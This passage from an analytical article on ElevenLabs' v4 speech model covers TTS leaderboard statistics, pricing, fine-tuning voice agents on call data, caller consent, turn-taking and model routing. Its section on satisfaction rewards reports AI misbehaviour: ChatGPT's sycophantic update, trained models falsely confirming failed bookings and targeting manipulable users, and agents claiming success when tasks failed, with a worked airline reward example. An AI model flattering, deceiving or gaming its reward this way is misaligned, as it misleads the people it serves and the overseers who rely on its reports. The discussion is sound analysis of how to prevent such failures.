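| 7 | Inworld Realtime TTS 1.5 Max | 1,196 ± 14 | $26.00 | $1.40 |
| 9 | Inworld Realtime TTS-2 (research preview) | 1,189 ± 14 | $20.80 | $1.12 |
| 10 | ElevenLabs Eleven v3 | 1,173 ± 12 | $100.00 | $5.40 |
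| 11 | MiniMax Speech 2.8 HD | 1,172 ± 12 | $100.00 | $5.40 |
| 20 | Fish Audio S2 Pro (open-weight) | 1,123 ± 14 | $15.00 | $0.81 |
| 26 | OpenAI TTS-1 HD | 1,102 ± 12 | $30.00 | $1.62 |
| 48 | Kokoro 82M (open-weight) | 1,055 ± 11 | $0.65 | $0.04 |

The top models have very similar scores. Simba's two-point lead over Alibaba's model implies that listeners would prefer Simba 50.3% of the time, and the margins of error are much larger than two points. Even v3, in tenth place, would win 42% of its comparisons with Simba.

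Before it released v4, ElevenLabs already had a stronger model than v3, the faster Eleven v3 Conversational. Later in August, that model scored about 1,220, according to Artificial Analysis' *v3 Conversational Quality Elo, Speed & Price Analysis*, which would have placed it third on the leaderboard from the start of the month. The gap between ElevenLabs' previous best model and first place was therefore much smaller than v3's tenth place suggests.

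OpenAI, which makes some of the strongest language models, is far behind in this ranking. Its highest-ranked model dates from November 2023. The newer GPT-Realtime-2, a speech-to-speech model that can hold a whole conversation, scored only 1,062 when used to read out text.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closer to the leaders than their ranks suggest. Simba would win about 65% of comparisons with Fish Audio S2 Pro, the best open-weight model. Listeners would prefer Kokoro, a very small model with 82 million parameters, to v3 in about a third of comparisons, though it costs less than a hundredth as much.

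This table predates the newest rivals. Cartesia released Sonic 3.6 in late August. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and the cheaper Flash-Lite TTS on 23 September, five days before v4. Deutscher (2026), in *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models*, reports that they took the top two places on an audio quality benchmark from the startup Hume AI. Alan Cowen, one of the two Google employees who announced the models, founded Hume AI, so the result is not fully independent.

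Flash TTS supports 130 languages and Flash-Lite 101, compared with more than 90 for v4. Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS supports 16 languages and 20 Chinese dialects, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里千问发布语音合成大模型Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS，登顶Artificial Analysis榜首* (2026). A company that needs Catalan or Chichewa can rule out most models on language coverage alone.

Models rank differently on speed. On Coval's board, Sonic 3.6 took nearly six times as long as Inworld's TTS Flash 2 to start speaking. Companies also tend to enter separate models for quality and speed. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS reached the top in July with its Plus version, which is for polished recordings, while a Flash version handles live conversation with a delay of around 300 ms.

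ElevenLabs divides its models in the same way, and the one ranked first is v4, not v4 Turbo. On the August board, MiniMax's faster model, Speech 2.8 Turbo, scored 26 points less than the HD version, and Inworld's, Realtime TTS 1.5 Mini, scored 64 less than Max. ElevenLabs' faster models have done better. Its older Turbo v2.5 scored one point more than Multilingual v2, and v3 Conversational scored about 47 more than the standard v3. Turbo may therefore be nearly as popular as v4, but confirming that would require votes on Turbo itself.

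### ElevenLabs' own listener tests

Staniszewski and Dabkowski report that about 75% of listeners preferred v4 in blind head-to-head tests. Their chart gives win rates from 65% to 81%, depending on the rival. Their headline claim omits the rivals' names and the number of listeners, which readers need to judge the result.

Reversing the Elo formula makes these rates comparable with the public ranking. If listeners prefer a model with probability p, its lead is

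R_A − R_B = 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

At 75%, p / (1 − p) is 3, the logarithm of 3 is 0.477, and the lead is 191 points. The last column below shows which model was about that far behind the leader on the August board.

| Share preferring v4 | Lead in Elo points | Model about that far behind first place in August |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 108 | Simba 3.0, 23rd |
| 75% | 191 | Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS, 59th |
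| 81% | 252 | Murf Speech Gen 2, 73rd |

The August leader could thus expect to win 75% of comparisons with the model in 59th place. To do as well against Simba 3.2, v4 would need a score of about 1,420, but no model on that board had more than 1,229. v4 may be that large an advance, and a lead of nearly 200 points on the Speech Arena would confirm it. More probably, ElevenLabs' test included weaker rivals or suited v4 better than the arena does.

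Cartesia's results for Sonic 3.6 are even harder to reconcile with the arena ratings. The company cited win rates of 92% in English, 91% in Spanish and 86% in French against its closest competitor, also from blind tests with native speakers, according to Compare the Cloud's *Sonic-3.6 takes both Artificial Analysis TTS leaderboard positions for Cartesia*. A 92% win rate corresponds to a gap of 424 points, which is more than the 420 points between the top of the August board, Simba 3.2, and the bottom, an Amazon voice from 2016.

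Sonic 3.6 had a much smaller lead in an outside test by Askable, a user research company. Askable ranked it first, but only 66 points ahead of its predecessor, Sonic 3.5, which came fourth. On the usual scale, that lead predicts a 59% win rate over Sonic 3.5 and a lower one over the models in second and third place. Askable used transcripts of real speech, full of half-finished words and corrections, which most models read badly.

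Company tests and public arenas can disagree even when both are fair. The choice of text may be the largest factor. If a model won 80% of comparisons on emotional scripts and 55% on everything else, a test made up only of emotional scripts would give it a lead of 241 points. Artificial Analysis takes its texts from customer service, assistants, knowledge sharing and entertainment. If only the entertainment quarter were emotional, the same model would win 61% overall, a lead of 80 points. ElevenLabs designed v4 for expressive speech, so expressive scripts are a natural choice for its tests, but the results would overstate its advantage at tasks such as reading out account balances.

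Dropping ties can also raise a reported win rate. If 60 of 100 listeners prefer A, 20 prefer B and 20 hear no difference, A's win rate is 75% when the company drops the ties and 70% when it splits them equally. Splitting them reduces A's lead from 191 points to 147. Artificial Analysis doesn't allow ties, so undecided listeners have to guess, which pulls results towards 50%.

A company also knows its own product better than its rivals'. Its staff know which of its voices suits a script and which settings work best, but they may run a competitor's model with the default voice. Artificial Analysis tries to avoid this by following each company's documentation and accepting no payment for listing a model.

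Sample size also affects how precise the result is. With 100 independent votes, a measured 75% win rate has a margin of about 8.5 percentage points, so the true lead could be from 119 to 282 points. With 1,000 votes, the range narrows to 167 to 217. Several votes from one person provide less information than the same number of independent votes because that person's tastes affect all of them.

### Other tests with other winners

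Independent testers don't agree on a single best model. In June, Vapi ranked xAI's Grok TTS first and Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 third on its Humanness Index. In late June, Artificial Analysis ranked xAI's model fifth on the Speech Arena, with 1,200 points. By early August, an entry called SpaceXAI TTS was 27th with 1,101. It had only 561 comparisons, far fewer than its neighbours, so Artificial Analysis may have restarted the model's record. Even so, the entry's 19-point margin of error is much too small to explain a fall of 99 points.

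Different tests measure different abilities, and few models are good at all of them. In RW-Voice-EQ Bench, no system came in the top five for all eight groups of abilities, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*. A model that read booking references and drug names reliably could be poor at expressing emotion, and vice versa. An overall ranking would therefore be of little use to a bank or an audiobook publisher, which could reasonably choose different models from the same results.

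### What an hour of speech costs

For two weeks from its release, ElevenLabs charged $22 per million characters for v4 and $11 for Turbo. An hour of speech contains roughly 54,000 characters, at 900 a minute, so it cost

0.054 × $22 = $1.19 with v4, and 0.054 × $11 = $0.59 with Turbo.

The assumed speaking rate changes these figures only slightly. Artificial Analysis assumes about 825 characters a minute, which gives $1.09 for v4, while ElevenLabs' rough rate of 1,000 gives $1.32.

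The launch offer made v4 look unusually cheap for an ElevenLabs model. According to Vapi, the company's standard rates in June were $100 per million characters for v3 and Multilingual v2, and $50 for the older Flash and Turbo models. At those rates, an hour of speech costs $5.40 or $2.70, respectively. The offer ended in mid-October. If v4's regular price is the same as v3's, an hour now costs about four and a half times as much as it did at launch.

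At $22 per million characters, v4 was in the same price range as the leading models from Google, Alibaba and Inworld, but at $100 it would cost ten times as much as Simba 3.2. The difference hardly matters for one audiobook, since ten hours of narration would cost $54 at $100 per million characters and $5.40 at $10, before any retakes. But a business whose agents speak for a million minutes a month would pay $90,000 a month at the higher price and $9,000 at the lower one.

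More expensive models did not reliably score higher on the August leaderboard. The top model was one of the cheapest, while v3 and MiniMax's Speech 2.8 HD were among the most expensive. ElevenLabs can justify a higher price with features the arena doesn't measure, such as audio tags, professional clones and the connection with ElevenAgents. List prices are only a guide to what large customers pay. For companies that sell subscriptions, Artificial Analysis estimates the price from the cheapest plan that includes at least a million characters, and assumes the customer uses 80% of the allowance.

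### How long first place lasts

Inworld led the Speech Arena on several dates between late 2025 and early June 2026. Its TTS 1 Max was first on 7 November 2025, according to Modular (2025), whose software ran the model. Magic Hour's *Text to Speech Model Leaderboard* (2026) shows its successor, TTS 1.5 Max, first on 7 April with 1,217 points. TTS 1.5 Max still led in early June, when Artificial Analysis gave it 1,208 points, four more than Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS.

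The lead then changed much more often. Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-TTS was first on 22 June, two points ahead of Google. Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus led on 20 July, Speechify's Simba 3.2 at the beginning of August, Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 in late August and Eleven v4 on 28 September. First place changed at least five times in under four months, or about once every 23 days. If that pace had continued, v4 would have lost the lead by late October, and first place would have changed about three times by early December.

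Some of these changes were due as much to chance as to progress. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus had 1,237 points on the day Alibaba announced it, but 1,227 two weeks later. Simba 3.2 then led with 1,229, fewer points than Alibaba's model had at its announcement. New models have few votes, so their scores fluctuate, and a company is most likely to advertise a ranking when its score is high. A "number one" claim in a launch post therefore tends to overstate a model's lead, even when the ranking was accurate that day.

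A model can also fall several places without getting worse. Eleven v3 was third in early June with 1,176 points and tenth two months later with 1,173. Almost all of the drop in rank came from new competitors and new versions of existing ones.

A small lead is a poor reason for customers to switch speech models. Listeners prefer a model with a 20-point lead only 53% of the time, and moving to another company can mean making new voice clones, rewriting audio tags and testing every script again. Inworld's Realtime TTS 1.5 Max led in early June and had fallen to seventh place by August, but listeners would still have chosen it about 45% of the time in a blind comparison with the new leader.

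## Fine-tuning models on a company's own conversations

A business whose models were trained on its own calls would find it even harder to switch suppliers. Murphy writes that "in the coming months" ElevenLabs will help businesses fine-tune certain open-source language models, as well as ElevenLabs' own voice models, on data from their live deployments. Each business would choose what it wants to improve, such as customer satisfaction or reliability, and ElevenLabs' researchers would help with the training, so the service will probably be more like a consulting project than a self-service feature at first.

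The announcement doesn't specify base models, prices or a launch date, and ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have published any since. The company already offers a narrower kind of fine-tuning. In November, it let all accounts fine-tune professional voice clones for v4 and v4 Turbo, which changes how an agent sounds but not what it does.

Because the fine-tuning is restricted to open-source LLMs, a customer whose agent uses a closed model would have to replace it. New agents on ElevenAgents use Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash by default, and Google doesn't release that model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An open replacement would have to gain enough from fine-tuning to make up for any difference in general ability, which is plausible on a narrow task. The customer might also gain some stability. OpenAI is shutting down GPT-5 on 11 December, so ElevenLabs has been moving agents that use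 it to newer models. A business that held its own fine-tuned weights could avoid a forced change like this, but Murphy doesn't say whether customers will receive the weights.

### From recorded calls to a new model

ElevenAgents already supports most of the necessary steps. It stores transcripts, and businesses can write criteria for judging each conversation, such as whether the agent confirmed the caller's identity. They can test a new version of an agent, then send it a share of live traffic. In November 2025, ElevenLabs announced Agent Coaching & Evaluation, a feedback layer that it promised would help agents learn from every interaction. The new offer would add training of the models themselves.

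Before training, the team has to set some calls aside for testing. It should split the calls by customer, because otherwise someone who calls twice about the same problem could appear in both the training and test sets. Testing on the most recent month's calls also helps, since prices and policies change.

Stored calls can show whether the new model chooses sensible replies, but not how callers would have responded to them. That requires a live trial, and small improvements take many calls to detect. A common rule of thumb for the number needed per version is

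n ≈ 16·p(1 − p) / δ²,

where p is the average success rate and δ is the difference to detect. To distinguish a model that resolves 82% of calls from one that resolves 80%, a business needs about 6,200 calls with each. If the measure is a survey that one caller in ten answers, it needs about 62,000.

### Copying good replies and rewarding good results

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. Let x be the conversation so far, together with any records the agent has retrieved, and let y₁, …, y_N be the words of a good reply. Training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to reduce

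−[log π_θ(y₁ | x) + … + log π_θ(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_{N−1})],

where π_θ is the probability that the model gives to each word. The good replies may come from experienced staff or from the agent's own successful calls. This method works well for tone, vocabulary and routine procedures. For a speech-to-text model, the examples would be recordings with corrected transcripts. The weakness is that the model also learns any bad habits in the examples.

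Reinforcement learning doesn't need a model answer. As in the post-training of speech models, the model makes several attempts and training favours the better ones. If r is the reward, the score that a rule gives each attempt, engineers usually maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β·log(π_θ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π₀ is the original model. The second term discourages the new model from drifting too far from the original, and β sets how strongly. The model can discover replies better than any in the company's records, but it can also discover ways to score well without helping anyone.

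According to Murphy, Staniszewski compared the offer to each company having its own reinforcement-learning stack. Such a stack includes the training tasks, the scoring rules, the software that runs many attempts, and the tests used to decide whether to keep the result. In his comparison, the tasks would come from a company's calls, and the reward would be based on measures it chose. Murphy does not specify a training method, and repeated supervised fine-tuning could also fit the description.

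Live calls are hard to use for reinforcement learning because each caller hears only one reply, so companies can't see what would have happened with a different one, such as offering an earlier flight. They can instead have the model repeat the same call safely with simulated callers and a copy of the booking system, or use methods that learn from individual good and bad outcomes.

### An airline's rebooking agent

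For an airline agent that handles cancelled flights, the training data for each past call might contain the transcript, the original booking, the seats available at the time, the agent's actions in the booking system, the final booking and the caller's survey answer. Supervised fine-tuning would use calls in which the passenger got a suitable flight and the agent followed the rules.

For reinforcement learning, the airline could define the reward as

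r = B + 0.2·S − 2·F.

B is 1 if the booking system shows the best available outcome, and 0 otherwise. When no suitable flight exists, the best outcome may be a refund or a transfer to a person. S is the caller's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, and F is 1 if the agent said something false or broke the airline's policy.

Suppose a simulated caller has to reach Boston by 9 a.m., and the model makes four attempts at the call.

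| What the agent does | B | S | F | Full reward | Satisfaction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books the right flight and admits that only a middle seat is left | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.7 |
| Says the passenger is booked, although the booking failed | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | −1.80 | 1.0 |
| Books a flight that lands at noon and says so | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Books the right flight but promises a hotel voucher against policy | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | −0.80 | 1.0 |

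A common method compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. With the full reward, the average is −0.345, so training makes the honest booking much more likely. It also makes the noon flight slightly more likely, but only because the other two attempts scored worse. With satisfaction alone, the average is 0.775, and training would make the honest booking less likely and the false confirmation and the forbidden voucher more likely.

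The weights in a formula like this are business decisions. If the penalty for F were 0.1 instead of 2, the illicit voucher would score 1.10, almost as much as the honest booking.

### Scribe v3 Medical and the finance model

ElevenLabs has already specialised models for whole industries. Murphy says Scribe v3 Medical, a speech-to-text model for healthcare, recognises thousands of medical terms much more accurately than before. His example is the pair cycloserine, a tuberculosis drug, and cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system.

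Specialised training can help a model distinguish cycloserine from cyclosporine. Suppose the sound favours cycloserine by three to one, but cyclosporine is 20 times as common in the model's general training data. The probability of cycloserine is then only 3/(3 + 20), or 13%. In a tuberculosis clinic where cycloserine is five times as common as cyclosporine, the same sound gives 15/(15 + 1), or 94%. Training on clinical speech changes a modern network's probabilities in a similar way, although the network doesn't do this calculation in separate steps. Limebear's *Medical speech to text* gives the example of "MS", which probably means mitral stenosis to a cardiologist and multiple sclerosis to a neurologist, so even a medical model needs information about which department is using it.

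Murphy gives no error rate for Scribe v3 Medical. ElevenLabs reports that the general Scribe v3 makes 27% fewer word errors than Scribe v2 on FLEURS, a test in 102 languages. But FLEURS consists of people reading ordinary sentences aloud, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well Scribe v3 Medical transcribes drug names dictated in a noisy ward.

Ordinary word error rate is also a poor guide to safety, because one wrong drug name in a 1,000-word dictation raises it by only 0.1 percentage points. Omi's *Benchmarking Speech-to-Text Models for Long-Form Medical Dialogue* therefore also counts errors on medical words alone, and found drug names two to five times as hard as other medical terms for almost every model. In its March 2026 results, Scribe v2 had an ordinary word error rate of 9.72%, compared with 8.34% for the best open model, from Microsoft. Corti (2026), a Danish company that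 sells medical speech recognition, reported an error rate of 18.1% for ElevenLabs on English medical terms and 1.4% for its own model. The two ElevenLabs figures are compatible because Corti's covers only medical terms, which are harder to transcribe than ordinary words. However, Corti was testing its own product, and both sets of results predate Scribe v3.

Appen's *Medical Speech-to-Text Benchmark* (2026) would be a better test of the new model. It uses 1,413 real dictations by physicians, 90.5 hours in all, and scores seven services, including Scribe v2, on whether they transcribe clinical terms in a form a clinician would accept. Running Scribe v3 Medical on the same recordings would show how much the specialised training adds. Rivals do publish similar figures. Deepgram, for example, reports 97.2% recall of medical terms for its Nova-3 Medical model.

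The financial services model is still in development, with no announced release date. Murphy gives EBITDA, a measure of company profit, as an example of a term a finance model learns. Some businesses may not need to wait for it or train a model of their own, because Scribe v3 Live accepts a list of up to 10,000 special terms, enough for a bank to enter the names of its funds and branches.

### When satisfaction becomes the target

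OpenAI had trouble with user ratings in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

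Researchers had already produced a worse failure in a setting close to the airline example. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the booking system failed and the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded, because they gave their rating before they could find out. In other scenarios, only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, yet the models learned to recognise those users and treat them differently. A quality check on a random sample of calls could easily miss behaviour that affects one caller in 50.

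The users in that study were simulated, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a milder version of the problem with real ones. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot to attract "love" reactions, which rose by 28% in a live trial. The model also learned to attract reactions in ways that didn't improve its answers, so the team had to balance that reward against others.

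An airline has an advantage here over the developer of a general chatbot, because it can check many outcomes in its own systems. A reward based on the final booking is much harder to game than one based on a survey. The airline can also delay the survey until after the flight, when the passenger knows whether the agent told the truth. *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) tested a similar idea with an AI shopping adviser, using language models as the shoppers who rated its advice. The adviser gave more useful advice when trained on ratings made after the shoppers saw the simulated results of a purchase than when trained on immediate ratings. A later study with real people supported this.

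A second model can screen conversations for manipulation before they enter the training data, but Williams and colleagues found that such filters sometimes led to subtler manipulation. A high β keeps the new model close to the original, which reduces the damage but also some of the benefit. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a release, even if the ratings were good. ElevenLabs' customers could do the same by setting minimum scores for honesty and compliance that a new model must meet, however much it raises satisfaction.

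### Callers' consent and ElevenLabs' data controls

Permission to record a call doesn't necessarily include permission to train a model on it. When a company says it records calls "for training purposes", most people take that to mean staff training. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and further justification to use information about health. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data doesn't automatically count as anonymous.

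In the United States, the supplier's rights over the data can matter as much as the announcement. People who had called companies including Verizon and Hulu sued Google under California's wiretapping law because its AI had processed their calls. In February 2025, a federal judge let the case, *Ambriz v. Google*, proceed. She reasoned that Google's ability to use the calls to improve its own models was enough at that stage, whether or not it had done so. A contract that lets ElevenLabs learn from a customer's calls for its general products could therefore expose both companies to similar claims.

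ElevenLabs' standard terms in 2025 allowed it to use customers' content to improve its models unless they opted out in their account settings. The business that holds the account makes that choice, not the people who call it. Murphy doesn't say whether data from the fine-tuning programme will stay separate from ElevenLabs' general training data.

The platform can reduce what a business stores by redacting names, health details and payment data. It can also replace them with labels for the type of information, so a model could still learn when to ask for a card number without being trained on real ones. Live transcription sends the original text alongside the redacted version, so developers have to discard the original. Redacting the words also leaves the caller's voice in the recording, which can be enough to identify them.

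Zero retention mode, the strictest protection, conflicts with fine-tuning because the system processes audio without storing it. Limebear recommends this mode for healthcare, but a hospital that uses it has no stored calls to train on. To fine-tune a model, the hospital would need separate recordings from patients who have agreed to their use in training.

If a caller asks a company to erase their data after a model has been trained on their calls, the company can delete the recordings, the transcripts and any facts its agent has stored about them, but it can't remove their influence on the model's weights. The dependable solution is to train again from the original model without that person's calls, which is possible only if the company has recorded which calls went into each version.

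## The Interaction Engine: taking turns and choosing models

Callers may make requests outside the task a model was fine-tuned for, so a voice agent needs a way to switch models during a call. At the New York Summit, ElevenLabs previewed a system for this, the Interaction Engine. According to Murphy, it handles turn-taking and interruptions and can pick a different LLM for each part of a conversation. A cheap model could first work out what the caller wants, and a frontier model, one of the most capable available, could handle harder tasks.

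Customers can't use the Interaction Engine yet. Murphy gives no release date, price or test results, and doesn't name the models or explain how the system recognises a hard task. ElevenLabs' release notes from the following week cover several improvements to turn-taking but not the Interaction Engine.

Some of the Interaction Engine's functions already exist in simpler forms. According to ElevenLabs' workflow documentation, developers who build a call as a workflow can manually choose a different LLM for each step. The company also offers "LLM cascading", which switches to a backup when an LLM fails, regardless of how difficult the request is. The Interaction Engine would add automatic LLM selection during the call.

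### How an agent takes its turn

The simplest method is to wait for silence. A detector separates speech from other sound, and the agent replies once the caller has been quiet for a set time. But people also pause mid-sentence. Suppose the chance that such a pause lasts longer than t milliseconds is e^(−t/300), which makes the average pause 300 ms. An agent that waits 500 ms would cut in on 19% of these pauses. Waiting a second would reduce this to under 4% but make every reply half a second slower.

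Newer systems also use the caller's words to predict whether they have finished. Someone who says "my number is four one five" and stops clearly has more digits to give. LiveKit trained its prediction model on call centre transcripts and on artificial dialogues full of addresses, phone numbers and card numbers. The previous version ended the caller's turn after each digit. The new one waits for the whole number, and LiveKit reports 39% fewer interruptions. Because the model reads a transcript, its predictions also depend on whether the speech-to-text system writes "forty two" or "42". AssemblyAI, which sells speech recognition to developers, also considers which field the agent is about to fill in. If the field is for a phone number, the system waits until it has a complete one.

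Intonation helps show whether a caller has finished speaking when the words alone don't. "I'd like to fly on Friday" could be a complete request, or the caller could be about to add "or Saturday, if it's cheaper". In English, a falling pitch on "Friday" suggests the caller has finished, while a level pitch suggests there is more to come. A system that uses only the transcript can't detect this difference.

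However the system makes its estimate, it needs a rule for when to speak. Let p be the probability that the caller has finished, a the cost of cutting in and b the cost of waiting needlessly. Speaking now has an expected cost of (1 − p)·a and waiting has an expected cost of p·b, so the agent should speak when

p > a / (a + b).

The default confidence threshold in Deepgram's *End-of-turn detection parameters* is 0.7, which is right if an interruption is about 2.3 times as bad as a needless wait. If the model never becomes confident enough, Deepgram ends the turn after a maximum silence, which is five seconds by default.

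ElevenLabs lets customers choose among three turn-taking settings, eager, normal and patient, rather than set a numeric value. ElevenLabs' *Conversation flow* recommends patient for collecting phone numbers and email addresses. A workflow can change the setting during a call.

An agent can also start preparing a reply before it determines that the caller has finished. In Eleven v3 Conversational, a feature called speculative turn-taking starts the LLM during the caller's silence. If the caller continues, the system discards the draft. A system that starts drafting whenever p reaches 0.4 would waste up to 60% of its drafts, so it would save time but use more tokens, the fragments of text by which LLM providers charge.

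### Interruptions and stopping cleanly

While the agent is speaking, it has to judge whether a sound from the caller is an attempt to interrupt. Many agents stop at any speech, but LiveKit's *Solving unwanted interruptions with Adaptive Interruption Handling* explains that "mm-hmm", a sigh or a cough can trigger the detector as easily as a real objection. ElevenLabs lets customers list short phrases for the agent to ignore, and Limebear gives "okay" and "mm-hmm" as examples. A fixed list may cause the agent to miss a real answer, such as an "okay" spoken just as the agent finishes a question.

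The speech-to-text model may also treat other people's voices as the caller's. ElevenLabs offers enterprise customers a separate model that detects a second voice and has the agent ask the caller to move somewhere quieter. The agent asks at most once per call, and the caller can't interrupt the request.

When an interruption is real, the agent has to stop the speech model and discard the audio it has already generated. A TTS model usually generates sound faster than the loudspeaker plays it, so several seconds of the old reply may be waiting in a queue. AssemblyAI tells developers to clear this queue as soon as its service reports an interruption. Similarly, browser calls now drop leftover audio, according to ElevenLabs' November release notes.

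The agent also needs to know how much of the reply the caller heard. The *Release notes* (2026) from Agora, a live-audio software company, describe measuring both how much audio the system meant to play and how much it played before an interruption. Suppose an agent takes eight seconds to describe a new flight and mentions a $75 change fee at the end. If the caller interrupts after three seconds but the conversation history contains the whole reply, the LLM will proceed as though the caller knew about the fee.

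### Cutting callers off or keeping them waiting

Full-Duplex-Bench tests how well voice systems handle pauses, turn changes, interruptions and sounds such as "mm-hm". Artificial Analysis runs part of it and separately measures how long systems take to start answering spoken reasoning questions. Both results in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* as of November 2026.

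| System | Full-Duplex-Bench score | Seconds to first audio |
|---|---|---|
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 98.9% | 8.83 |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 98.4% | 1.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 96.1% | 1.18 |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Mini | 95.8% | 0.62 |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | 94.1% | 0.57 |
| Deepslate Opal | 85.7% | 0.44 |
| Raon SpeechChat | 86.2% | 0.04 |

In this selection, the fastest systems handle turns worst, and the system with the best score takes almost nine seconds to answer. It may spend much of that time reasoning about the question, so the table can't show how long each system deliberately waits. A longer delay doesn't guarantee good turn-taking, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took 2.99 seconds and scored only 74.3% when set to reason at length. ElevenLabs' two models balance speed and turn-taking well, scoring a few points below the best with much shorter delays.

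Turn-taking has improved quickly at some companies. A Google preview model from September 2025 scored 30.3%, its December successor 44.0% and Gemini 3.8 Live 96.1%. OpenAI had less room to improve because its August 2025 model already scored 93.9%.

People who try these systems seem to care about speed. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes a test in which paid participants talk live with two unnamed systems and choose the one they prefer. Faster systems generally did better. In August, the minimal-reasoning version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live came first, although it scores only 72.3% on Full-Duplex-Bench. The participants had assigned tasks, such as ordering takeaway, and may have hesitated less than someone calling about a disputed bill.

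ElevenLabs agents have an optional "soft timeout" that plays a phrase such as "Let me think" when the LLM is slow to respond. ElevenLabs recommends setting it to three seconds. The feature could matter more once the Interaction Engine is available, because a frontier model may need longer than the cheap model that answered the previous question.

### How model routing works

Model routing sends each request to the model judged best suited to it, given cost and ability. A router can follow fixed rules, such as sending every refund request to the stronger model, or it can be a small model that estimates how hard each request is. Another method is to try the cheaper model first and send the requests it can't handle to the stronger one. ElevenLabs hasn't disclosed which method it uses.

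The savings can be large because LLM prices vary widely. In May 2026, Softcery's *Choosing LLMs for AI Agents in 2026* listed input prices of $0.10 per million tokens for Qwen 3.5 Flash and $5 for Claude Opus 4.7. ElevenLabs charges providers' published rates without a markup, so its customers would keep the savings if the Interaction Engine followed the same policy.

Suppose a business handles 1,000 calls, each with 16 easy agent turns and four hard ones. The LLM reads 4,000 tokens of instructions, records and conversation on every turn. The bills below exclude the cost of the LLM's output.

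| Method | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 | Total for 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model throughout | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| Routing with no mistakes | $6.40 | $80 | $86.40 |
| Cheap model throughout | $8 | $0 | $8 |

Routing saves $313.60, or 78%. If the router misclassifies a hard request as easy in 3% of calls, the cheap model fails, and an employee spends $5 worth of time fixing each failure, these 30 calls cost $150 and cut the saving by nearly half. If this happens in more than 6.3% of calls, it would cost less to use the frontier model for every call.

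Prompt caching lowers that limit. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and Softcery puts the price at 10% to 25% of the normal rate. If three quarters of the tokens qualify for the 10% rate, the frontier model costs $130 instead of $400, and routing saves only about $102. The business can then afford mistakes in 2% of calls. Switching models may reduce the saving further, because the new model may have to process the whole conversation at full price.

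By the same figures, using Opus for one turn without caching costs about two cents more than using Qwen. If a mistake costs $5, the extra two cents are worth paying whenever Opus has more than a 0.4% chance of preventing one. It therefore makes sense for a router to choose Qwen for greetings and questions about opening hours, but seldom for anything that changes a booking or an account.

### How routing goes wrong

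A request can look easy until the agent looks up the details. "Can you move my flight to Friday?" is routine unless the passenger bought the ticket through a partner airline. A router that uses only the caller's words would select the cheap model, which may not detect that the request is too hard for it. Artificial Analysis found a related problem in its arena, where some agents sounded as though they had completed a task when the final action in the software had failed. If the router measures success from the conversation alone, it could count such a call as a good result for the cheap model, so it is safer to check the booking system.

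Changing models during a call can also cause trouble. The second model's replies might contradict an earlier promise or differ noticeably in style. The business has to test its rules with both models and with the handover between them. It also needs a record of which model produced each reply, or it won't know whether to correct the model or the router.

### Evidence from systems with a fast and a slow model

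Two versions of Google's Gemini 3.8 Live show how much a good router could gain. On τ-Voice, Sierra's test of simulated customer service cases, the ordinary version resolved 30.1% of cases and the Extended Thinking version resolved 68.6%. According to Artificial Analysis, they cost $0.84 and $3.50 per hour of the caller's audio, respectively. But the extra reasoning didn't help with the arena's simpler tasks, where the ordinary version completed 93.2% and the Extended Thinking version 89.1%. Participants also preferred talking to the ordinary version.

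Suppose the stronger version can resolve every case that the cheaper one can. It then adds 38.5% of cases, and a perfect router would send it only those. The cost would be

0.615 × $0.84 + 0.385 × $3.50 = $1.86 per hour,

a little over half the price of the stronger version, with the same 68.6% success rate. A router that chose the same share of cases at random would cost as much but resolve only about 45%. (Artificial Analysis measured the costs on a different test, so the real saving could differ.) A real router would fall somewhere between these results, and a published figure of this kind would be the most useful evidence for the Interaction Engine.

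OpenAI already divides the work in a similar way. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* describes GPT-Live, released on 8 July 2026, in which a voice model talks to the user and passes harder questions to a reasoning model in the background, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. Artificial Analysis has since tested two other versions. The one labelled Astra, at medium reasoning effort, resolved 74.5% of τ-Voice cases at $5.83 per hour, and the one labelled Sol, at low effort, resolved 59.3% at $4.47 per hour. Their preference scores differed by only ten points, so a stronger background model can resolve many more cases while callers hardly notice a difference in the conversation. Both τ-Voice results come from a single trial.

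### One model that listens and speaks at once

GPT-Live's voice model is also an example of the main alternative to ElevenLabs' chain of models, the fused or speech-to-speech model. Simpler versions work one turn at a time, but a full-duplex model listens and speaks simultaneously. If u₁, u₂, … are short slices of the caller's audio and a₁, a₂, … are the agent's, the model repeatedly predicts

P(a_t | u₁, …, u_t, a₁, …, a_{t−1}).

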